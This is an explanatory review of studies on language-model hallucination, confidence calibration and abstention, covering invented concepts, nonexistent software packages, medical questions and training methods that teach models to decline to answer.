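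They started with real terms and names from 17 sources, including medical, scientific and legal vocabularies and lists of events, and recombined the parts. For example, they replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only combinations with no exact match in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, which left more than 62,000 invented terms and names. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. A language model judged whether each response abstained.

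Jung and Gonen tested six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on the full set. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated in 73.3% of its responses and Mistral 7B in 33.9%, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so in only 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. The highest of these rates is ten times the lowest, although the models would all run on similar hardware.

The six models also hallucinated more often when asked what something meant (33.4% of responses on average) than when asked whether it existed (16.2%). The difference was extreme for gpt-oss-20b. At its lowest reasoning setting, it accepted about 5% of invented names as real when asked directly, but supplied a place for 80% of them when asked where they were. The model often had enough information to reject a name but did not use it when the question assumed the name was real.

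Jung and Gonen also tested models of different sizes within each of two model families, using a smaller set of 1,060 invented terms and 1,200 invented names. The table averages their results over the four kinds of question.

| Model | Invented terms | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
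| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |

Hallucination in Qwen 3 fell steadily as model size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion. When asked where an invented event or place was, the 32B model made up an answer 43% of the time, compared with 16% for the 14B model and 33% for the 1.7B model. In Llama 3, the 70B model's rate was twice the 8B model's on terms and four times as high on names. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading proprietary model, averaged 23%, well above Qwen 3 8B's rate.

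Jung and Gonen do not establish why the rates rose. A larger model may have more associations with each fragment of an invented name, so that the name seems partly familiar. This would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that a little knowledge makes ignorance harder to recognise. Differences in later training could also explain the rise, and two model families are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

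A third possibility is that some small models refuse to answer too often. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more than other models on common, real ones. The 70B model may look worse partly because it answers more questions of every kind. Jung and Gonen did not include Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3 70B in their comparison with real concepts, so they did not test this explanation.

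Reasoning models hallucinated more than most of the others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an average hallucination rate of 47% across the same questions. gpt-oss-20b averaged 49% at its low reasoning setting and 36% at medium, counting only responses in which it reached a final answer.

### Models specialised in medicine and law

Jung and Gonen tested whether models trained on medical text are better than general models of the same size at recognising that a medical term does not exist.

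| Field | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, hallucinated about half as often as the general model, though it still treated nearly half of the invented medical terms as real. The other two specialised models, BioMistral and SaulLM, did worse than the model they started from. The models in each pair are the same size, so the differences must come from the additional training. The results for BioMistral and SaulLM are consistent with the concern that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer, but Jung and Gonen did not test that explanation.

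These results are probably relevant to real but rare concepts too. Across eight models, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on real ones that appeared at most 15 times in the text collection (0.755, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation with abstention on common concepts was only 0.322. A model that makes up a meaning for an invented disease may therefore do the same for a rare one.

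The measured rates can be too high or too low. One of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", combines a real drug with a real kind of skin inflammation, so a model that explains it may be interpreting ordinary words rather than inventing a disease. Abstentions can also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information about related concepts in 17% of them.

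### Programming requests that cannot succeed

Software offers a useful test because public registries list existing packages, which are ready-made code that programmers can download and reuse. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy and gave them to 17 open-weight models.

Some requests were mathematically impossible, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in a data stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named something plausible that did not exist, such as a package called express-fastrouter. A few contained other traps, including misspelled package names. A response counted as a hallucination if the model wrote code based on the false premise, even if it first warned that the request might be impossible. Two-thirds of the hallucinations included no such warning.

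| Model size | Theoretically impossible | All plausible but nonexistent items | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities. Their advantage was smaller on nonexistent items, and smaller still on JavaScript and Rust packages. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671 billion parameters, accepted all 22 invented packages in those two languages.

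A likely reason is that textbooks and lecture notes repeat the well-known impossibility results, so a model with more capacity learns them, but almost no text lists packages that don't exist. To reject an invented name, a model has to treat the name's unfamiliarity as evidence that there is no such package. It can do this reliably only if it has learned the names of most real packages or has learned to express doubt about unfamiliar ones.

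Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 closely matched requests that were possible, and the models wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 responses, so blanket refusal does not explain these results.

However, the groups differ in more than size. The four smallest models all date from 2023 or 2024, and the five largest from 2025 or 2026. Dasu and colleagues also compressed every model up to 32 billion parameters to 4 bits per parameter, which can remove stored knowledge, and ran the larger ones at full precision. A recent small model can do better than the averages suggest. Gemma 4 31B, from 2026, hallucinated on 29% of all the impossible requests, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

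OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models at the same time, so comparing them avoids the difference in dates. Both came with most of their parameters already compressed to about 4 bits. Each hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The 120b model hallucinated slightly less often than the smaller one on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent items (80% against 79%).

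In another family, the larger model hallucinated less. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate fell from 69% with 7 billion parameters to 37% with 32 billion, and both versions date from 2024 and ran in 4-bit form. Larger models can also learn to resist invented names. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, hallucinated on only 31% of requests about nonexistent items. But it sometimes reasoned for so long that it used up its output limit, and it gave no answer to 28 of the 361 requests. Greater size can therefore reduce hallucination, but how much depends on how the developer trains the model.

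### Packages that models invent themselves

In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, the user usually supplies the false name. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models themselves invent package names when answering ordinary programming questions. These invented names create a security risk because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models often invent and wait for programmers to install it.

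"We Have a Package for You!" generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked the recommended packages against the Python and JavaScript registries. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% named a package that did not exist. The average rate was 21.7% for open-weight models and 5.2% for commercial ones.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, because the commercial and open-weight models also differed in other ways. The commercial models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. Most of the open-weight models had between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters, came from other developers and had different training data. Spracklen and colleagues also compressed all of the open-weight models. The smallest open-weight model, a version of DeepSeek with 1.3 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate of that group, 13.63%.

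How freely a model recommends packages may explain some of the variation. Spracklen and colleagues found that models naming a wider range of packages tended to invent a larger share of them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a later test of eight models. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters produced the most package names, 100,896, of which 48% were false. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model produced the fewest.

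When Spracklen and colleagues later asked four models whether particular packages were real, three correctly judged more than 75% of the names they had produced themselves. One of the three was an open-weight DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters. Like gpt-oss-20b with the invented names, this small model, when asked directly, could often detect a falsehood it had stated earlier.

Two years later, much of the gap between open-weight and commercial models had disappeared, at least among the strongest ones. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five newer models and found that they invented packages at rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, so publishing a model's parameters does not in itself make it invent more packages. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower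 rate (3.6%) than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 (4.1%).

Churilov did not test small open-weight models and warns that they may still hallucinate at rates like those of 2024. The newer models may also have seen the test questions during training, because the questions had been public since January 2025. Some of the difference between studies could come from how they check names. Checking names against the live registries and removing those that were not invented, such as correct import names, lowered Churilov's measured rates by about a fifth.

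When DeepSeek V3.2 answered ordinary questions, about one in twenty of the packages it mentioned did not exist, but it treated all 22 of the false JavaScript and Rust packages that Dasu and colleagues named in their prompts as real. That a model rarely invents names unprompted is therefore poor evidence that it will flag a false name supplied by a user.

### Which errors become rarer with size

Larger models make fewer errors caused by missing common knowledge. They identify more people and things, and are more likely to recognise a request that contradicts a well-known theorem. Errors of detail also become rarer with size, but more slowly, as one would expect if models with limited storage lose rare facts first.

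Size has a much less consistent effect on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. The gpt-oss models guess at similar rates even though one knows much more than the other, and the largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models tested on invented concepts were less cautious than smaller ones. Size helps least with the error of treating a plausible invented name as real, and models of the same size differ widely in how often they make this error.

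A hospital that moves from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family should expect more correct answers to closed-book questions. It would need a separate test to find out whether the new model also invents less about unfamiliar drugs. That test needs made-up drug names to show how often the model invents information, and real ones to show whether it simply declines too often. The hospital would also need to test separately how well either model keeps to a supplied document.

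## How confident small models are when wrong, and which ones decline to answer

To abstain well, a model needs a signal of doubt. This could be the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, or how consistently it answers a repeated question. In small open-weight models, stated confidence is usually the weakest of these signals.

A confidence signal can be well calibrated and still be useless for catching errors. If a model is right nine times in ten and always states 90% confidence, its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Identifying them requires discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong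 one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

To measure calibration error, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. An error of 0.50 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 50 percentage points on average.

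### The confidence a model states

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) asked 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence score out of 100. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5 family.

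| Parameters | Science: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Misconceptions: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 34% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 22% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1.5B | 67% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 43% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3B | 75% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 59% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 7B | 88% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 14B | 92% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

Larger models look much better calibrated because their accuracy rises towards their stated confidence, which hardly changes with size. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Discrimination, or how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, improves much less. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost no help in finding the other 11%.

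A user can correct the calibration by testing a model on questions with known answers and rescaling its confidence to match. One method, Platt scaling, turns a stated confidence *c* into

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) + *b*))

with *a* and *b* chosen to fit the test results. This reduced Gemma 3 1B's calibration error on the science questions from 0.69 to 0.03. But rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so any cut-off on the new scale lets through exactly the same answers as some cut-off on the old one. The AUROC cannot change. Gemma 3 1B was right on only a quarter of the questions, and after rescaling it mostly reports low confidence in everything.

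A simpler method, temperature scaling, drops *b* and only divides the logarithm by a positive number. The logarithm is positive for any confidence above 50% and stays positive after the division, so the rescaled confidence can't fall below 50%. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 22.4% of the misconception questions correctly, so if all its stated confidences are above 50%, its calibration error after temperature scaling is at least 0.276, close to the 0.283 that Shen measured.

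Shen also tried to find a confidence cut-off for each model that would keep errors to at most 20% of the answers given, with 95% certainty, based on a trial of 200 questions. This worked for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on the science questions, and the 14B model on the misconceptions. Both models could still answer nearly all the science questions. On the misconceptions, the 14B model would answer 44% of the questions and get 14% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% if it answered them all. Handing more than half of the questions to a person would therefore cut the error rate by only about a third. No combination met a 10% limit, partly because 200 questions are too few to guarantee such a low rate.

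Results on clinical questions are similar. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions, consisting of 655 medical licensing questions and two rewordings of each. For each question, the models had to divide 100 points of confidence among four possible answers.

| Model | Right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
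|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 46% | 74% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2-72B | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 64% | 59% |

Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when wrong than when right. No model's confidence was more than six points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and Omar and colleagues found no consistent link between that gap and model size. Overall confidence fell with size in the two open-weight families, unlike in Shen's results. Omar's larger models have about 70 billion parameters, well beyond Shen's range, and dividing points among options may draw out more doubt than asking for a single score.

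Hard questions make the overconfidence worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters got between 16% and 29% right on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On four easier tests, stated confidence was often at least as well calibrated as token probability. A model's stated confidence can also disappear when the prompt's wording changes. With one phrasing of a task of judging film reviews, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence score from only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies.

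A model whose stated confidence is unreliable can still contain a better signal of whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern in the numbers models compute while answering that tracked whether the answer was likely to be right, and a separate, almost unrelated pattern that determined the stated confidence. Adjusting the second pattern to match the first reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which people who run open-weight models have.

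### The probability of the answer itself

Reading token probabilities is simpler. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the software running it can report that letter's probability. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared this probability with stated confidence on 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

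| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Token probability was a better signal than stated confidence of whether an answer was right in all nine models tested. Phi-3-Mini, the smallest, gave about 30% of its answers a token probability above 92%. Of those, 82% were right, compared with 45% of the rest. The best cut-off on its stated confidence split its answers into two groups that were right 58% and 55% of the time. Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cut-off to suit these questions, so the cut-offs may work less well on new ones.

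How well token probability separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the material. On questions from mainland China's medical licensing exam, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Token probabilities can also be far too high. On MMLU-Pro, their calibration error was 0.50 for Gemma 3 4B but only 0.09 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Longer answers raise another difficulty because a model can word the same fact in many ways. If it divides its probability between "Paris", "It was Paris" and "The French capital", each wording has a low probability even though their combined probability is high.

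### Agreement across repeated answers

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by comparing meanings. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, the semantic entropy is

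−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all groups. If ten answers all name Paris, the entropy is 0. If eight name Paris and two name Lyon, it is 0.72, and if the answers divide evenly among five cities, it is 2.32. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Low entropy is less reassuring, since a model that repeats the same false answer every time also scores 0.

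Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested these signals on open models answering short factual questions. Software withheld the same number of lowest-confidence answers under each method. Of the withheld answers, 59% were wrong when the software ranked answers by token probability, and 85% were wrong when it used semantic entropy. Token probability therefore seems to work less well for written answers than for single letters. But semantic entropy is slow on a laptop because the model has to answer every question several times.

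*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asks a model a multiple-choice question only twice, the second time with "I don't know" as an extra option. If the model's choice changes in any way, the software treats the question as unanswered. In tests on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the method cut wrong answers from 40 to 20 per 100 questions, but it also discarded about nine right ones.

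Offering "I don't know" as an extra option reduced wrong answers only from 40 to 38 per 100, because the models rarely chose it. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B changed two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another option, so switching answers revealed its uncertainty far more often than choosing "I don't know" did.

*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 200 questions about events in 2020 and 2022, such as who won a tennis title or a Nobel prize. Each model answered each question 150 times. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed with human ones in 88% of a sample. For many questions, the same model gave both right and wrong answers. Right answers tended to resemble one another more than wrong ones did, although the two sets overlapped heavily.

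On average, 80.9% of the answers to the questions that Ricco and colleagues analysed were wrong, ranging from 66% for Phi-4 to 88% for Mistral 7B. These figures don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use, partly because the analysis left out the 22% of questions that a model almost always got right or almost always got wrong (fewer than five wrong or fewer than five right answers). The models also had no training as assistants, ran in 4-bit form and chose their tokens with a lot of randomness. The prompt asked for extensive answers with added detail, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

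Ricco and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from failures to retrieve stored facts, but five right answers in 150 are weak evidence that a model has stored the fact. One question was which country won rugby's Six Nations Championship. A model that picked one of the six teams at random would be right about 25 times in 150 and would pass the filter. The variation does show that one answer from a small model can be a poor guide to its next answer to the same question.

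### MiniCPM5 and the low rate that comes from declining

The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests whether models decline to answer when they are unsure, which most very small models rarely do. In May 2026, the company behind the benchmark reported in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* that comparable models under 2 billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. Qwen3.5 0.8B, for example, scored −89, which means its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by 89 per 100 questions.

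MiniCPM5-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer OpenBMB, scored −1 and had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the September leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, at 1%, compared with 12% for the next lowest. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Together, the score and the rate imply that MiniCPM5-1B answered about 1% of all questions wrongly and fewer than 1% correctly. It declined almost every question, and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

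The result puzzled at least one user, who asked on the model's download page whether it was a mistake. OpenBMB replied that most of the questions were beyond a model of this size, which could achieve a good rate by "frequently refusing to answer or stating that it does not know". It warned against taking the result as a sign that the model knows a lot and said readers should consider it alongside the answer rate and accuracy.

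Declining nearly every question is reasonable for a model that could answer almost none of them. But this doesn't show whether MiniCPM5-1B would also decline easy questions that it could answer. Its tendency to decline must come from training rather than its size, because a 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenBMB released about two weeks earlier scored −85 in Artificial Analysis' tests.

MiniCPM5-2B, which followed in September, answers more often. The table compares it with Qwen3.5 9B, using figures Artificial Analysis published that month. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy, scores and answer rates.

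| | MiniCPM5-2B (2.6B) | Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong | 21% | 69% |
| Declined or partly right | 71% | 15% |
| Guess rate when ignorant | 22% | 82% |
| Error share of answers given | 72% | 81% |
| Combined score | −12 | −53 |

MiniCPM5-2B gives less than a third as many wrong answers as Qwen, but only half as many right ones. Qwen would score higher with no penalty for errors, but MiniCPM5-2B leads once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a sixth of the credit for a right one. An answer from either model is still more likely to be wrong than right. gpt-oss-20b did worse overall, scoring −63 at its high reasoning setting, so at least 63% of its responses were wrong.

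The table doesn't show which model is better at choosing what to decline. Zhang and colleagues argue that such comparisons require models to answer the same share of questions, because a model can lower its error count just by declining at random. If a filter kept only Qwen's 29 most confident answers per 100 questions, five or six of them would be right if Qwen's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, and 16 if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. MiniCPM5-2B gets eight right out of 29, so Qwen with a confidence cut-off could do better or worse.

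The benchmark's October revision has new leaders. Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest guess rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. MiniCPM5-1B's absence from the top three suggests that Artificial Analysis had not tested it on the new questions, since a model that declines almost everything would still have a very low rate. A model can have a low guess rate and still know a lot. Gemini 4 Carbon also has the highest combined score, 54, and its score and guess rate together imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

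### How developers train a model to abstain

*R-Tuning* (2024) identifies the questions a model can't answer, labels them "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on these labels together with correct answers to the other questions. But the labels fit only the model that produced them, and further training can make them out of date. The model can also learn to decline questions it could have answered, which is called over-rejection. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) is one of several later attempts to reduce both over-rejection and hallucination.

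*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed labels with rewards. During training, the model produces several responses to the same question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −1. Training then makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and becomes more likely. If the other answer is correct instead, the abstention has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. The rewards therefore encourage abstaining on questions the model keeps getting wrong and discourage it on those the model can sometimes answer. Rewards for accuracy alone subtract a point for abstaining as well as for wrong answers,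 which removes this effect.

Wei, Yang and colleagues tested this on two small models with four sets of factual questions. The table gives the average closed-book results, and the error shares are recalculated from those averages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Error share of answers given | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Wrong | Error share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 73% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 62% |
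| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 79% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 54% | 19.9% | 33.5% | 63% |
| Rewards for accuracy alone | 28.6% | 70.6% | 71% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 40% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers made both models stop abstaining altogether and give fewer right answers. This fits the concern that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess.

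R-Tuning reduced Llama's wrong answers by more than a third, but it also lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the answers Llama still gave were no more reliable than before. TruthRL removed more than 60% of Llama's wrong answers and lowered its accuracy by only about one point. It lowered Qwen's accuracy by four points, nearly a fifth of its right answers. Qwen lost a larger share of its right answers on the hardest set, MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Its right answers on that set fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, while its wrong ones fell from 76.7% to 5.3%.

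These comparisons with the untrained models understate how much accuracy is lost to abstention. Rewarding accuracy alone would have raised Qwen to 28.6% and Llama to 36.7%, which is ten points higher than with TruthRL for Qwen and nearly six points higher for Llama. Even after TruthRL, each model was wrong on two in five of the questions it answered.

The size of the reward also matters. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information before answering, and added a small fixed reward for refusing. Without first learning from examples, a model given a reward of only 0.05 refused 99.9% of the time. When the model had learned from examples first, raising the reward increased its precision but severely reduced the number of correct answers.

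A developer can train a model only to answer correctly and have separate software withhold its low-confidence answers. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with TruthRL using the same starting models and training data. Their software estimated confidence from the model's internal numbers, and they set it to answer the same share of questions as TruthRL. The method's answers were wrong less often than TruthRL's, by 1.5 percentage points on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points.

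They also found that TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy on the original model at choosing which answers to withhold. About 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage came from giving more correct answers. With semantic entropy, the operator can also change the cut-off without retraining, for example to withhold more answers about drug doses than about visiting hours. TruthRL's answer rate barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

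Refusals can also be more useful than a bare "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that have no answer as written, for instance because a detail is missing. The model learned to refuse to guess and then name the missing information or ask for it. A nurse who asks for a child's dose without giving the child's weight could then supply the weight and ask again.

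## Clinical tests that plant a false detail in the prompt

Doctors and nurses often include a case history when they ask a model about a patient, and the history may contain a mistake, such as a mistyped result, an outdated entry copied forward or a misheard symptom. A planted-detail test imitates this by putting one invented fact into an otherwise ordinary prompt and checking whether the model accepts it. Abstaining well is harder here than on a quiz question because the model can handle most of the prompt and nothing marks the part it should doubt.

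### One invented detail in each of 300 cases

In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 simulated case descriptions, or vignettes, which physicians validated. Each contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. For example, a vignette might describe a man with chest pain, give his pulse and blood pressure, and report a raised level of a blood protein that doesn't exist.

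The vignettes came in short and long versions with the same medical content. Six models responded to them under three conditions: standard settings, a prompt designed to reduce hallucination, and a temperature of 0, which removes randomness from the choice of tokens. This produced 5,400 outputs, which equals 300 × 6 × 3, so the 300 vignettes presumably include both versions.

According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, warned that the input might be wrong or never mentioned the detail.

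Without a warning, the models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average, with reported rates from 50% to 82%. GPT-4o did best under standard settings, at 53%, and a distilled DeepSeek model did worst, at 82.7%. DeepSeek has released distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and Medical Economics doesn't give the size of this one, so its result can't be used as a rate for small models.

The scoring rule lets a model pass by leaving the invented detail out of its answer. Leaving it out avoids spreading the error but doesn't alert the clinician to the false entry in the record. The rule may also help explain why short vignettes produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones. The invented detail makes up more of a short case, so an answer is more likely to mention it.

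### What a warning and a lower temperature changed

The mitigating prompt added one line that, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* (2025), reminded the model that the information provided might be inaccurate. The average hallucination rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", which is roughly true of GPT-4o but overstates the average drop of one third.

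The warning contained no medical facts, so it must have worked by changing how the models used information from their training. They may have become better at identifying the invented detail, or they may have started flagging everything as doubtful. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every vignette contained an invented detail, so a model that flagged every test, sign and condition would have scored perfectly. Running the same vignettes without the invented details would show how often the warning makes the models flag real ones.

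The hallucination rate doesn't count false alarms, which could outnumber the errors that the warning prevents. If ten of a hospital's 1,000 case histories contained an invented detail, the warning would reduce the number of invented details that a model accepts from about seven to about four, at the average rates in the study. If it also led the model to question a genuine detail in 5% of the other 990 histories, staff would have to deal with about 50 false alarms to avoid two or three errors. The 5% is an assumption, and a hospital would need to know the real figure before adding the warning to every prompt.

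Setting the temperature to 0 produced no significant improvement. A model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

probability of token *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

As the temperature *T* approaches 0, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and the model gives the same response each time. Lowering the temperature does not change the scores, so if the most likely response treats the invented blood protein as real, the model only gives that response more consistently.

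In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the planted-detail test on GPT-5, a newer model from the same developer as GPT-4o. The table compares the two models.

| Model | No warning | With warning | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

GPT-5, the newer model, accepted the invented detail more often by default but responded much more strongly to the warning. It seems able to avoid accepting most invented details when a prompt calls for it, but usually doesn't otherwise. The comparison doesn't show the effect of model size, because OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

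A later experiment led by Mount Sinai tested 20 models, all open-weight. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that the experiment used 601 cases, of which 501 were variants of 50 templates and 100 came from a database of real hospital records. Each case contained an instruction, sometimes an unsafe one, and the model chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Reminders to check the instruction or refer it to someone else reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

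This experiment tests whether the model obeys a bad instruction, so its rates are not comparable with those for invented details. The reminder's relative reduction of about 39% is still similar to the average reduction of one-third in the vignette study. The experiment also repeated each prompt, and the model made the same kind of choice every time in 80.4% of the groups of ten matching runs. In some of the other groups, it switched between safe and potentially harmful choices, so a hospital that tests each case only once could miss an unsafe response.

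### False recommendations in real discharge notes

The vignette study used things that do not exist, while a second study from the same group, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used false medical advice, most of it about real things. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie* (2026) describes the study's three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation added; health myths from Reddit; and 300 short vignettes written by physicians. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

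The researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts. (Mount Sinai's announcement says nine models and more than a million prompts.) The neutral version asked the model whether the text contained medically incorrect or fabricated information. Ten other versions added a faulty argument to the claim, such as that many people supported it. The table combines results from Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, and from Henry Miller's account for Science-Based Medicine.

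| Material | Argument added to the claim | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | None | 32% |
| Discharge notes | None | 46% |
| Social media | None | 9% |
| All three kinds | A senior clinician endorses it | 35% |
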